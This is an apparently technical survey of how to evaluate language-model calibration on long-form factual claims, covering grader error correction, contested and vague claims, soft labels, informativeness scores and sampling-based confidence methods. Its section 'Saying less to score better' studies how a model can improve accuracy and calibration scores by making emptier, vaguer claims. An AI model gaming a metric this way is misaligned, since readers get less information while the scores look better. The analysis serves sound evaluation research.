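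When claims are labeled supported, inconclusive or unsupported, an analyst should keep all three labels and report accuracy twice, once counting inconclusive claims as false and once excluding them. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train a model to give confidences above 0.8 to supported claims, about 0.5 to inconclusive ones and near 0 to unsupported ones. The 0.5 is a convention, so if 80% of the inconclusive claims are true, a model that follows it will be underconfident about them.

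### What grading errors do to a calibration curve

Even a good grader bends the calibration curve. Let $s$ be the share of true claims that it grades true, and $f$ the share of false claims that it wrongly grades true. If a fraction $a$ of the claims at some confidence level are true, the measured accuracy at that level is

$$g = s\,a + f\,(1-a).$$

Take a grader with $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.15$, and a perfectly calibrated model, so that $a$ equals the confidence.

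| Confidence and true accuracy | Contribution of true claims | Contribution of false claims | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.015 | 0.87 |
| 0.75 | 0.7125 | 0.0375 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.285 | 0.105 | 0.39 |

The model looks slightly overconfident at 0.9 and clearly underconfident at 0.3. If half its claims were at each level, its measured ECE would be 0.06 instead of 0. The errors can also hide real overconfidence, since a model that gives a confidence of 0.39 to claims that are true 30% of the time would appear perfectly calibrated.

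If 75% of a model's claims are true, this grader's two kinds of error would cancel, and it would give the model the right overall score. A grader can therefore reproduce an average almost perfectly, as FActScore's did, and still distort both ends of the calibration curve.

If the analyst knows $s$ and $f$, solving the equation for $a$ recovers the true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{g - f}{s - f}.$$

At a measured accuracy of 0.39, this gives $(0.39 - 0.15)/0.80 = 0.30$. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

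The formula assumes that $s$ and $f$ are the same at every confidence level. They often differ, because obscure facts tend to be hard both for the model to know and for the grader to find. Suppose the grader accepts only 80% of true claims at confidence 0.3. Measured accuracy there is 0.345, and correcting it with the overall $s$ of 0.95 gives 0.24. A perfectly calibrated model therefore looks underconfident before the correction and overconfident after it. Estimating the error rates separately for low and high confidence fixes this.

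The correction also magnifies random error in $g$. Dividing by $s - f = 0.80$ makes that error 1.25 times as large, and a weak grader with $s - f = 0.4$ would make it 2.5 times as large. In a small bin, the corrected accuracy can fall below 0 or above 1. The formula corrects the estimated accuracy of a group of claims but cannot identify which verdicts are wrong.

### Grading whole answers, and biases the grader shares

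Some answers don't split well into claims, such as an explanation whose value depends on how its parts connect. A person or model can instead grade the whole answer against a rubric. Huang and colleagues, whose method predicts a probability for every grade, had GPT-4 give marks from 0 to 5. On ASQA, a dataset of questions that need long answers, those marks correlated with human judgments at 0.76, compared with 0.48 for the dataset's own automatic measure. On one of their other datasets, the automatic measure was better.

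Rubrics often combine accuracy with relevance, coherence and helpfulness. The confidence must then refer to the same combined score, as it must when relevance weights are used. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that model graders also tend to favor longer answers.

A grader's preference for length is especially harmful if the confidence also depends on length. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, separated two cases. Grading errors unrelated to the confidence pull AUROC toward 0.5 but don't favor any confidence method. With the grader above and 70% of claims true, for example, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as about 0.74. Errors that share a cause with the confidence, such as length, make some methods look better or worse than they are.

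Suppose short and long answers are each right 70% of the time, and a method gives short answers a confidence of 0.9 and long ones 0.5. The true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader wrongly rejects 40% of the correct long answers and makes no other mistakes, the measured AUROC is 0.64.

Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in practice when they tested eight confidence methods with seven graders on question-answering tasks. One method multiplies token probabilities, so longer answers get lower confidence. Several common graders score an answer by its word overlap with a reference, which can also penalize long answers. Answer length alone was a competitive confidence signal under graders that compared wording or numerical representations of the text, but it ranked last under model graders. The model graders also agreed best with people on 450 hand-labeled answers, and the researchers recommend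 them if they are first checked against human labels for the task. The tests covered questions with a single answer, so the size of the effect on long text is uncertain.

Length is the easiest shared cause to spot, but Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary and writing style could have the same effect when models both state their confidence and grade the answers. Using one model in both roles adds to the risk. Bouchard and colleagues, for instance, had Gemini 2.5 Flash split and grade answers from five models, including its own. The grader could consult Wikipedia articles, which limits the problem, but it might still read familiar phrasing leniently.

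### Auditing the grader

An audit starts by checking the extraction on a sample of answers. The analyst lists the claims by hand and counts what the extractor missed, invented or split too finely. *DecMetrics* (2025) automates part of this check by using a model to estimate whether the extracted claims together cover the original text. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* recommends deleting any claim that the original text does not support.

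For the verdicts, people label a random sample of claims from every confidence level. They should not see the model's confidence or the grader's verdict, and they should be free to search beyond the grader's source. Otherwise the audit will repeat the grader's blind spots. Here is an invented result for 200 claims:

| | Grader says true | Grader says false |
|---|---|---|
| True by hand | 133 | 7 |
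| False by hand | 9 | 51 |

The grader agrees with the people on 92% of claims, but the rows give $s = 133/140 = 0.95$ and $f = 9/60 = 0.15$, the same rates that raised measured accuracy from 0.30 to 0.39. An audit should therefore report both rates as well as overall agreement. If the analyst oversamples claims that the grader rejected, they need to reweight the counts to match the full set before computing either rate.

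Human labels also need checking. *DeepFact* asked specialists with doctoral-level training to label claims from reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. The specialists labeled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of those claims contained planted errors, so the figure does not estimate accuracy on ordinary claims. Over four rounds, AI agents then challenged existing labels with evidence and the specialists decided each dispute, which raised accuracy on the hidden claims to 90.9%. Reviewing only disputes misses errors that the grader and the annotators share, so an audit should also recheck some of the claims on which they agree.

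The sample must contain enough false claims. With 60 of them, the 95% confidence interval for $f$ in the table runs from roughly 0.08 to 0.26. At a measured accuracy of 0.39, that uncertainty alone puts the corrected accuracy between 0.19 and 0.36. Labeling more false claims by hand would narrow this range, but grading thousands more claims by machine would not.

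## Claims that are vague, partly true or contested

A rain forecast is easy to score because by midnight it has either rained or not. Calibration needs an event of this kind, and some claims don't supply one. The trouble with them is different from a grader's mistakes on clear claims. Even a grader who knew every fact about Elin Marsh, the fictional hydrologist, would have to make a further decision before marking these invented examples true or false:

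| Problem | Claim | What the grader knows |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "Marsh made significant contributions to hydrology" | 140 papers cite her book, but "significant" has no agreed threshold |
| Partly true | "Marsh won the Lindqvist Prize in 1971" | She won it in 1973 |
| Ambiguous | "Elin Marsh was born in Dundee" | The hydrologist was born in Dundee, but a novelist of the same name was born in Leeds |
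| Contested | "Ice jams caused the 1952 flood" | Experts who have read the same records disagree |

Some contested claims turn on values instead of evidence, such as "Marsh was right to support the dam".

Disagreement between graders is a poor way to find vague, partly true or contested claims. Song and colleagues examined nine claims on which their annotators disagreed. Some disagreements came from different readings of the claim or the evidence, but others came from mistakes, long claims or indirect evidence. In *Peerify*, two language models labeled 800 claims from peer reviews and disagreed slightly more often on objective claims (41.4%) than on subjective ones (38.2%). Asking annotators to flag their own doubts may work better. In *VeriTrail* (2025), agreement fell to 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator reported being uncertain, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is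 chance.

### Options for each kind of claim

The simplest way to handle a vague claim is to leave it out. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims, has a "Claim Too Vague" label for claims that annotators can read but can't interpret precisely, such as "Ohio is the best state". Meyer and colleagues likewise left subjective advice out of their study. But a model can then write any number of empty compliments without affecting its score, so the analyst should report how many of each model's claims were excluded for vagueness.

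Rewriting the claim as "at least 100 papers cite Marsh's book" makes it clearly true or false. But the analyst chooses the threshold, and if the book has 140 citations, the claim is true at 100 and false at 200. The model's confidence in the original wording also doesn't apply to the new wording, so the analyst has to ask the model for a new confidence estimate.

Partly true claims can often be split into a true claim and a false one. "Marsh won the Lindqvist Prize in 1971" splits into "Marsh won the Lindqvist Prize", which is true, and "she won it in 1971", which is false. As with any finer splitting, the easy extra claim raises measured accuracy. Other claims don't split, such as "the dam halved flooding" when it cut flooding by 40%. The analyst can give these graded labels. *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (2020) uses false, half-true and true.

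With graded labels, the model needs to give a probability for each grade, as it does for whole answers marked from 0 to 5. *VeriTrail* avoids grades by using the label "Not Fully Supported" both for claims with a refuted part and for claims with no evidence either way, so a claim with a wrong year counts the same as a claim about an invented prize.

Context may resolve an ambiguous claim, and the analyst then adds the missing detail, such as the word "hydrologist". When it doesn't, excluding the claim can discard clear information too. The extraction prompt in *UNH at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) instructs a model to discard the whole sentence, including any clear parts, unless a group of readers would probably agree on its meaning. People also disagree about which claims are too unclear to judge. Annotators for *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) marked whether each statement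 could be checked at all. "The senator said the earth is flat" can't be checked because it could refer to any senator. In 342 cases, at least one annotator thought a statement could be checked and another thought it was impossible to check.

Alternatively, the model can spread its confidence over the possible readings $r$:

$$\Pr(\text{true}) = \sum_r \Pr(r)\,\Pr(\text{true} \mid r).$$

Suppose "Elin Marsh" has a 0.9 chance of meaning the hydrologist and a 0.1 chance of meaning the novelist. A model is 0.95 confident that the hydrologist was born in Dundee and 0.02 confident that the novelist was, so its combined confidence that "Elin Marsh was born in Dundee" is true is 0.857. A grader who always assumes the hydrologist would make this model look underconfident. Recording 0.95 and 0.02 separately and scoring the one that matches the grader's reading is safer.

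The grader also has to keep to one interpretation throughout an answer. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a biography of Dick Hanley that mixes facts about a figure in American football with facts about a swimmer. FActScore checks each fact separately, so it can find support for every claim in a biography that matches no real person. Automatic confidence estimates may not catch the problem, because Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Certainty* that methods that work well on unambiguous questions do little better than chance on ambiguous ones.

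Excluding contested claims removes the topics on which readers may most need to know how settled the answer is. An analyst can instead rewrite the claim about the flood as "most hydrologists who have studied the 1952 flood blame ice jams", which a survey could settle, but the claim is then about hydrologists rather than the flood. The analyst can also keep the original claim and use the share of judges who call it true in place of a true-or-false label.

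Before computing that share, the analyst must decide how to count judges who can't tell. In *AmbiFC* (2021), five annotators judged whether Wikipedia passages supported or refuted a claim. They split between "supported" and "neutral" on 20,366 passages, between "refuted" and "neutral" on 10,778, and between "supported" and "refuted" on only 6,248. If 60% of judges say true, 10% say false and 30% can't tell, the share is 0.60 with the undecided judges included and 0.86 without them.

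The analyst might also give more weight to reliable judges, as *ViClaim* (2025) does in labeling claims in videos. But if reliability means agreement with a reference label, this weighting will reduce the influence of judges who have good reasons to disagree with that label.

A cruder approach to contested topics checks only whether answers contain hedges. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes instructions for an AI auditor that gives a model questions such as whether seed oils cause inflammation. The instructions assume that a well-calibrated model would hedge at least 67% of the time, so the auditor tests whether more than 33% of the answers contain no hedge. This can expose a model that treats open questions as settled, but it can't establish calibration, because the test doesn't account for how divided opinion is on each question and a model could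 pass by hedging on a random 67% of its answers.

### When 60% of judges call a claim true

Suppose 100 judges consider the claim that ice jams caused the flood, and 60 call it true. The analyst can turn these votes into a label in two ways. A majority label is 1, because most judges said true. A soft label is the share itself, 0.6. For a confidence $c$, the Brier score is

$$(c-1)^2 \text{ with the majority label}, \qquad (c-0.6)^2 \text{ with the soft label}.$$

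The best confidence is therefore 1.0 with the majority label and 0.6 with the soft label. The analyst could also score $c$ against each judge's vote and average the results:

$$0.6\,(c-1)^2 + 0.4\,c^2 = (c-0.6)^2 + 0.24.$$

The best confidence is again 0.6. The extra 0.24 comes from the disagreement between judges, and no model can remove it.

| Confidence | Majority label | Soft label | Average over single votes |
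|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Majority labels also make the best confidence for a claim depend on the number of judges, when the judges are a random sample from a larger population. If 60% of the population would call a claim true, the chance that a majority of the panel calls it true is 0.65 with three judges, 0.68 with five and about 0.98 with 101. The best confidence rises accordingly. With soft labels, it stays at 0.6 regardless of panel size.

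### The argument against majority labels

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that a model should count as perfectly calibrated if it predicts exactly what share of people will choose each label, and that it doesn't when calibration is measured against the majority label. They used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its creators chose pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Given "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom", for example, 35 people thought it followed that the woman was sewing, 34 saw a contradiction and 31 chose neither.

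The researchers built an "oracle" that gives each label its exact share of the human votes, yet its ECE was worse than that of a trained model. The oracle's top choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 1, but its average confidence in that choice is only about 0.75 because people disagree. Its ECE is therefore 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, had an accuracy of 0.74 and an ECE of 0.14. Temperature scaling, a standard adjustment that softens all of a model's probabilities by the same factor, reduced RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03.

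Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the vote shares on each item. Their strictest measure is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{DistCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |f_k - \pi_k|,$$

where $f_k$ is the model's probability for label $k$ and $\pi_k$ is the share of people who chose it. For a claim that is either true or false, this is just the distance between the confidence and the share who say true. The oracle scores 0. Temperature scaling, which had looked so effective, only moved RoBERTa's average from 0.26 to 0.22, and it reduced the number of items on which the model matched people almost exactly. Two other measures compare how undecided the model and the people are, and whether they rank the labels in the same order.

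DistCE needs many votes on every claim. With a single vote per claim, the expected absolute error in the flood example is $0.6(1-c) + 0.4c$, which is lowest at $c = 1$. The measure would then reward the same false certainty that majority labels reward. An analyst with only one vote per claim should use squared error.

One reply is to keep ECE and change the labels. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, count an answer as correct if it matches the label of a randomly chosen judge. Their toy dataset included a group of items on which judges split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling with majority labels reduced the ECE measured against those labels from 0.033 to 0.011, but raised the ECE measured against random judges from 0.063 to 0.096.

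On ChaosNLI, a RoBERTa model adjusted to majority labels had an ECE of 0.106 when measured against the votes of randomly chosen judges. Adjusting it to the full vote shares reduced the error to 0.032, and adjusting it to one randomly drawn vote per item reduced it to 0.028. For a fixed budget, single votes on many claims may therefore be enough to correct a model's overall confidence.

However, a single vote per claim isn't enough to identify which claims are contested, and ECE still measures only averages. Suppose all judges accept half of the claims and 20% accept the other half. A model that gives every claim a confidence of 0.6 has an ECE of 0 when one randomly chosen judge labels each claim, but its DistCE is 0.4. The instance-level measures that Baan and colleagues proposed therefore remain useful.

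Another reply is that votes do not always reflect the truth. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that the distribution of votes is the ground truth wherever the uncertainty is genuine. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) warns that such votes contain noise as well as signal. For example, if 30% of judges overlook the record of Marsh's birth, the right confidence that she was born in Dundee is still close to 1. Vote shares suit the claim about the flood but not the one about the birthplace, so an analyst has to sort claims into these two groups before scoring them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether the labels for a task behave as if there were one shared truth or several valid interpretations.

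The choice of judges also matters. Baan and colleagues concede that one population's votes can't be universally correct and that an average can hide differences between subgroups. If 90% of engineers and 30% of ecologists accept a claim, an equal mix of the two has an average acceptance rate of 60%, which describes neither group.

In the later paper *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) trace much of the dispute to two meanings of the same number. A probability of 0.5 might mean that people are evenly split or that the model doesn't know. The researchers consider both kinds of information useful but doubt that one probability can convey both. They propose using the model's probabilities to represent human opinion and a separate estimate for the model's chance of error. For the flood, a model might predict that 60% of hydrologists would blame ice jams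 and state 0.9 confidence that the true figure is between 50% and 70%. A survey could check both statements.

Majority labels are still defensible when the instructions specify one interpretation. If the analyst tells judges that "significant" means at least 100 citations, a judge who disagrees with the majority has probably made a mistake.

Model graders are also hard to check when a claim has more than one reasonable rating. According to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), the usual ways of comparing these graders with people can select one that performs 34% worse than the grader chosen by a method that allows for several correct ratings. An analyst who plans to use a model to grade contested claims should therefore let the human judges mark every rating they consider reasonable.

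### Saying less to score better

A model can also avoid errors by making vaguer claims. Suppose it gives exact publication years with a confidence of 0.6 and is right half the time. Its ECE is 0.1 and its Brier score is 0.26. If it instead names only the decade, with a confidence of 0.95, and is right 95% of the time, its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.0475. Accuracy and calibration both improve, but the reader learns less. Proper scoring rules don't prevent this, because they reward honest confidence in whatever claim the model makes, regardless of how useful the claim is.

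Being vaguer is often the right choice, of course. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born and got "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958". All three are wrong, but "1958" is right. To give credit for such answers, they built a set of about 12,000 questions with correct answers at several levels of detail. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, the levels are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level. Its informativeness depends on the most detailed level $i$ that it matches:

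$$\text{informativeness} = e^{-\lambda(i-1)}.$$

A wrong answer or "I don't know" gets 0. The analyst chooses $\lambda$, which sets how quickly the value falls. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the three birthplaces score 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

Yona and colleagues also had a model sample several answers and state what they had in common. With PaLM 2-M, this reduced wrong answers from 50% to 35–37%, about the same as methods that let the model decline to answer. But the model said "I don't know" to 7% of questions, compared with 20% under those methods, and gave correct but less detailed answers to 20%, compared with 5%. Yona and colleagues caution that coarse answers are easier to guess. For example, a model could answer "Russia" because a name sounds Russian.

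Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, set a target accuracy and make each claim vague enough to reach it. Ordinary calibration keeps the claim and adjusts the confidence. Their method does the reverse, in four steps:

1. Sample 100 answers to a question and group those with the same meaning.
2. Start with the most common answer and add the answers closest to it. For the date of Brexit, 2019 joins 2020 before 2016 does, even if 2016 is more common.
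3. Have a language model write one claim that covers all the answers in the set.
4. Use questions with known answers to find how large the sets must be for the claims to reach the target accuracy.

On two question-answering datasets, accuracy on new questions stayed within the range that the method guarantees, though the guarantee doesn't cover whether the answers are useful. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to rewrite claims at different levels of confidence. It kept the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level shown. For "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994", it produced "born in the year 1994" at a middle level. At a higher level, it said that Díaz was born on a day that is not a typical birthdate, a claim that is almost impossible to get wrong but gives the reader very little information.

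### Scoring informativeness as well

Detecting such empty claims requires a measure of how much each claim rules out. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, count how many entities of the same type fit the description:

$$I = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{number that fit})}{\log(\text{number of that type})}.$$

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so the vaguer version keeps about 70% of the information. "Is a person" scores 0, and the claim about Díaz's birthday would score close to 0. The score depends on how rare a claim is, not how relevant, so what Marsh ate on a particular Tuesday would score highly even if no reader of the biography wanted to know it.

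Goren and colleagues used this measure to compare making doubtful claims vaguer with deleting them. They plotted the share of unsupported claims against the information retained and measured the area under the curve, where smaller is better. Across five models, making claims vaguer reduced the area by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact questions. Readers and model judges generally preferred the vaguer answers to the originals, though how strongly they did so varied between models.

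Deleting uncertain details may not make an answer fully accurate. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) describes a model trained to drop its least certain details until it meets a requested level of accuracy. At the strictest setting, 23.6% of its answers contained only verified facts, compared with none from the other methods tested.

A single score can combine truth and detail. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, give 1 point for a supported claim in its original form, 0.6 for a supported vaguer version, 0 for an omitted claim and −1 for any unsupported claim. They took 11,705 claims that GPT-5.4 wrote in answer to LongFact questions and compared several ways of editing them:

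| Treatment of doubtful claims | Share of remaining claims supported | Detail kept | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave unchanged | 0.923 | 1.000 | 0.846 |
| Delete | 0.988 | 0.925 | 0.902 |
| Make vaguer or delete, preset thresholds | 0.993 | 0.863 | 0.852 |
| Make vaguer or delete, tuned thresholds | 0.987 | 0.938 | 0.913 |

The preset thresholds produced the most accurate text, but they discarded so much detail that it scored barely higher than the unedited answers.

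The points also determine how specific a model should be. A specific claim with probability $p$ of being supported scores $2p - 1$ on average, and a vaguer version with probability $q$ scores $1.6q - 1$, so the specific claim is better when $p$ is more than $0.8q$. Suppose a model is 0.7 confident that Marsh's book came out in 1964 and 0.95 confident that it came out in the 1960s. The year would score 0.40 on average and the decade 0.52, so the model should give the decade. If a supported vague claim earned 0.4 points instead of 0.6, the decade would score only 0.33 and the model should give the year. The points for a vague claim should depend on what the user needs, and an analyst should set them before seeing the results.

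None of these scores measures whether the confidence in the final claim is calibrated, so the analyst still needs ECE or the Brier score too. The comparison between models is fairest when both must answer at the same level of detail. For example, if both must give the year a book came out, and "the 1960s" counts as not answering, neither can improve its calibration by giving only the decade.

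## Estimating claim confidence by comparing sampled answers

Once the claims are fixed and graded, each one still needs a confidence estimate. A common method is to give the model the same prompt several times and see which claims recur. Facts that the model has learned well should recur across answers, while guesses should vary. In an example from *LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), sampled answers about Ramesses IV mostly agreed that he was the third pharaoh of Egypt's Twentieth Dynasty but gave different dates for his reign.

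The method needs only the model's text, so it works on models that outsiders can't inspect. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) states the method's assumption in three mathematical forms and reports support for it on eight datasets of questions, summaries and database queries.

### The basic procedure

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Send the same prompt $m$ more times. The temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, must be above 0 so that the answers can differ.
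3. Check whether each sampled answer supports each claim. The checker can be a language model or a natural language inference (NLI) model, which is a smaller classifier that judges whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither.
4. Average the results for each claim.

For a claim $c$ and sampled answers $r_1, \dots, r_m$, the consistency score is

$$\text{confidence}(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[r_j \text{ supports } c],$$

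where the bracket counts 1 if the answer supports the claim and 0 otherwise.

Take the false claim that Elin Marsh, the fictional hydrologist, studied at the University of Glasgow. Suppose the model writes ten more biographies of her. Four name Glasgow, one names Edinburgh and five leave out her education. The confidence depends on what the analyst does with the five silent answers:

| Formula | Calculation | Confidence |
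|---|---|---|
| Supported over all samples | 4/10 | 0.4 |
| Supported over supported plus contradicted | 4/(4 + 1) | 0.8 |

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* tested both formulas on three small models and three sets of prompts. Dividing by all samples did better in all nine comparisons, with an ECE of 0.06 to 0.14, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for the other formula, and an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84, compared with 0.59 to 0.66. This is probably because nothing contradicts an invented detail that rarely comes up. If one sampled answer repeats an invented prize and nine don't mention it, the prize gets a confidence of 0.1 when dividing by all samples and 1 under the other formula.

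Even the better formula only estimates how often the model would include a claim in an answer to this prompt, which doesn't directly measure the probability that the claim is true. The two match only if, say, claims that appear in 40% of answers are true 40% of the time, and an analyst has to check that against graded claims.

The score also depends on the sampling temperature. At temperatures near 0, the samples are almost identical, so nearly every claim gets a confidence of 1. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the temperature strengthened the link between their score and factual accuracy up to a point and then weakened it. An analyst should therefore keep the temperature fixed and report it with the results.

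### Claims against whole answers

LUQ replaces the yes-or-no check with a probability. For each sampled answer $r_j$, an NLI model gives a probability $p_e$ that the answer entails the claim and a probability $p_c$ that it contradicts it. The confidence is

$$\text{confidence}(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{p_e(r_j, c)}{p_e(r_j, c) + p_c(r_j, c)}.$$

The original LUQ applies this to sentences, and LUQ-Atomic applies it to claims. Another version, LUQ-Pair, compares each sentence with a sampled answer one sentence at a time and keeps the best match, because NLI models are less accurate on long texts.

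Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores over each answer and compared this uncertainty with the share of claims that were true, using biographies from six models. The correlation ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. It was slightly stronger for LUQ-Atomic, but that version and the grader both used ChatGPT to split the text, which may have favored it. GPT-4 declined to answer about 13% of the prompts, all about lesser-known people, which left fewer unreliable answers to detect. The researchers wanted to rank answers and did not measure calibration.

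LUQ's formula leaves out the NLI model's third outcome, "neutral", which is the natural label for an answer that doesn't mention the claim. Suppose such an answer gets 0.04 for entailment, 0.95 for neutral and 0.01 for contradiction. LUQ gives it a score of 0.8, while $p_e$ alone gives 0.04. LUQ can therefore count an answer that doesn't mention the claim as support for it, much as the second formula in the Glasgow example ignores such answers.

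### Graphs of claims and answers

Counting the sampled answers that support a claim gives each of those answers equal weight. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, also consider the other claims in those answers. They split several sampled answers into claims, merge the duplicates and link each answer to every claim it supports in a graph. A claim's consistency score is the fraction of answers linked to it. Other measures of a claim's centrality also use the rest of the graph.

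The most successful in their tests was closeness centrality, which is high when a claim is a short distance from everything else. With $m$ answers and $n$ distinct claims, a version scaled to a maximum of 1 is

$$\text{closeness}(c) = \frac{m + 2(n-1)}{\sum_{v \ne c} d(c, v)},$$

where $d(c,v)$ is the number of lines on the shortest path from $c$ to another claim or answer $v$. Here is an invented graph with three answers and four claims:

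| Claim | Answers that support it | Consistency score | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Dundee | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrote *Rivers Under Ice* | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Advised Norway | 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Won a medal | 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

The last two claims each appear in one answer. The claim about Norway scores higher because its answer shares more claims with the others.

Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on biographies and on paragraphs about a wider range of subjects. Closeness had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 on the biographies, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the consistency score, and it also did better on the other subjects. False claims tended to be farther from other claims in the graph. Like Zhang and colleagues, they tested ranking but not calibration. Closeness is poorly suited to use as a probability because, with ten answers and 75 distinct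 claims, no claim can score below about 0.49 as long as every two answers have a claim in common.

### Asking about each claim separately

A different approach is to turn each claim into a question and put that question to the model several times. Every answer then addresses the claim, so silence is no longer a problem. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers that have the same meaning and measure how widely they are spread. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

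$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Suppose a model is asked "Which university did Elin Marsh attend?" ten times and answers Glasgow four times, Edinburgh four times and St Andrews twice. The entropy of these answers is 1.05, on a scale from 0 when all ten agree to 2.30 when all ten differ. Dividing the entropy by 2.30 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence of 0.54.

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so nine answers for Edinburgh and one for Glasgow give the same confidence, 0.86, as nine for Glasgow and one for Edinburgh. An analyst should therefore also check that the most common answer agrees with the claim.

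Separate questions can also expose an error that several long answers share. When a model starts a biography with the wrong profession, it tends to add details that fit the error. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes biographies that Llama 3.3 70B wrote of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Three of five sampled answers supported the claim that he was an Irish architect, which gave the claim a consistency score of 0.6. One of these biographies went on to name a firm, a tower and two awards, and all 11 of its claims were false. In three answers to a separate question about Byrne's profession, the model said "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

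IUQ (Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification) uses such answers to test each claim. The model writes up to three questions about claim $c_i$ and answers them without seeing the biography. It then estimates the degree $X_q$, from 0 to 1, to which the answers to question $q$ contradict that claim and the ones before it. The claim's faithfulness is

$$F(c_i) = 1 - \frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{q \in Q_i} X_q,$$

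where $Q_i$ is the set of questions. For Byrne's profession the three answers had contradiction scores of 0.5, 1 and 1, so the faithfulness was 0.17. Each claim also inherits a penalty from the unfaithful claims before it, which fades with distance:

$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \bigl(1 - F(c_j)\bigr)\,e^{-\lambda(i-j)}.$$

A large penalty is meant to lower confidence below what the consistency score alone would give. But the paper's final formula defines uncertainty as the consistency score multiplied by the penalty. Taken literally, this gives an uncertainty of 0 to a claim that no sample supports, so anyone reproducing the method should check the released code.

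Fan and colleagues tested six models on 50 biographies and 50 LongFact topics. IUQ's average AUROC was 0.86 on the biographies and 0.74 on LongFact, compared with 0.83 and 0.72 for the consistency score. Removing the inherited penalty made little difference, lowering the average for biographies from 0.856 to 0.849 on four of the models. They did not measure calibration.

### A comparison under the same conditions

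These studies used different models, topics and graders, so their AUROCs don't show which method is best. Bouchard and colleagues compared all of these approaches except IUQ on the same answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, with ten more samples per prompt. For the question-based methods, the model answered one question per claim six times.

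To check for bias in the grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers had GPT-4o regrade 400 sampled claims from each of four models. The two graders agreed on 89% to 92% of the claims, and agreement was no lower for Gemini 2.5 Flash's own claims.

The ranges below cover the five models:

| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | ECE, biographies | ECE, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
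| Claim against whole answers, $p_e$ | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.14–0.17 |
| Graph, closeness | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.09–0.21 | 0.12–0.21 |
| Graph, PageRank | 0.69–0.77 | 0.66–0.72 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.67–0.73 |
| Questions, share of answers that don't conflict | 0.62–0.65 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.17–0.29 | 0.22–0.27 |

The best method in each of the ten combinations of model and dataset had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80. Comparing claims with whole answers was best in three combinations and within 0.01 of the best in the other seven. Using $p_e$ alone ranked claims better than LUQ's formula in all ten, as expected from the problem with neutral answers.

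The graphs added much less here than in Jiang and colleagues' tests, perhaps partly because fewer claims had tied scores. With five answers and yes-or-no checks, a consistency score can take only a few values, and closeness separates claims that would otherwise be tied. Bouchard and colleagues' NLI probabilities vary continuously, so they produce few ties.

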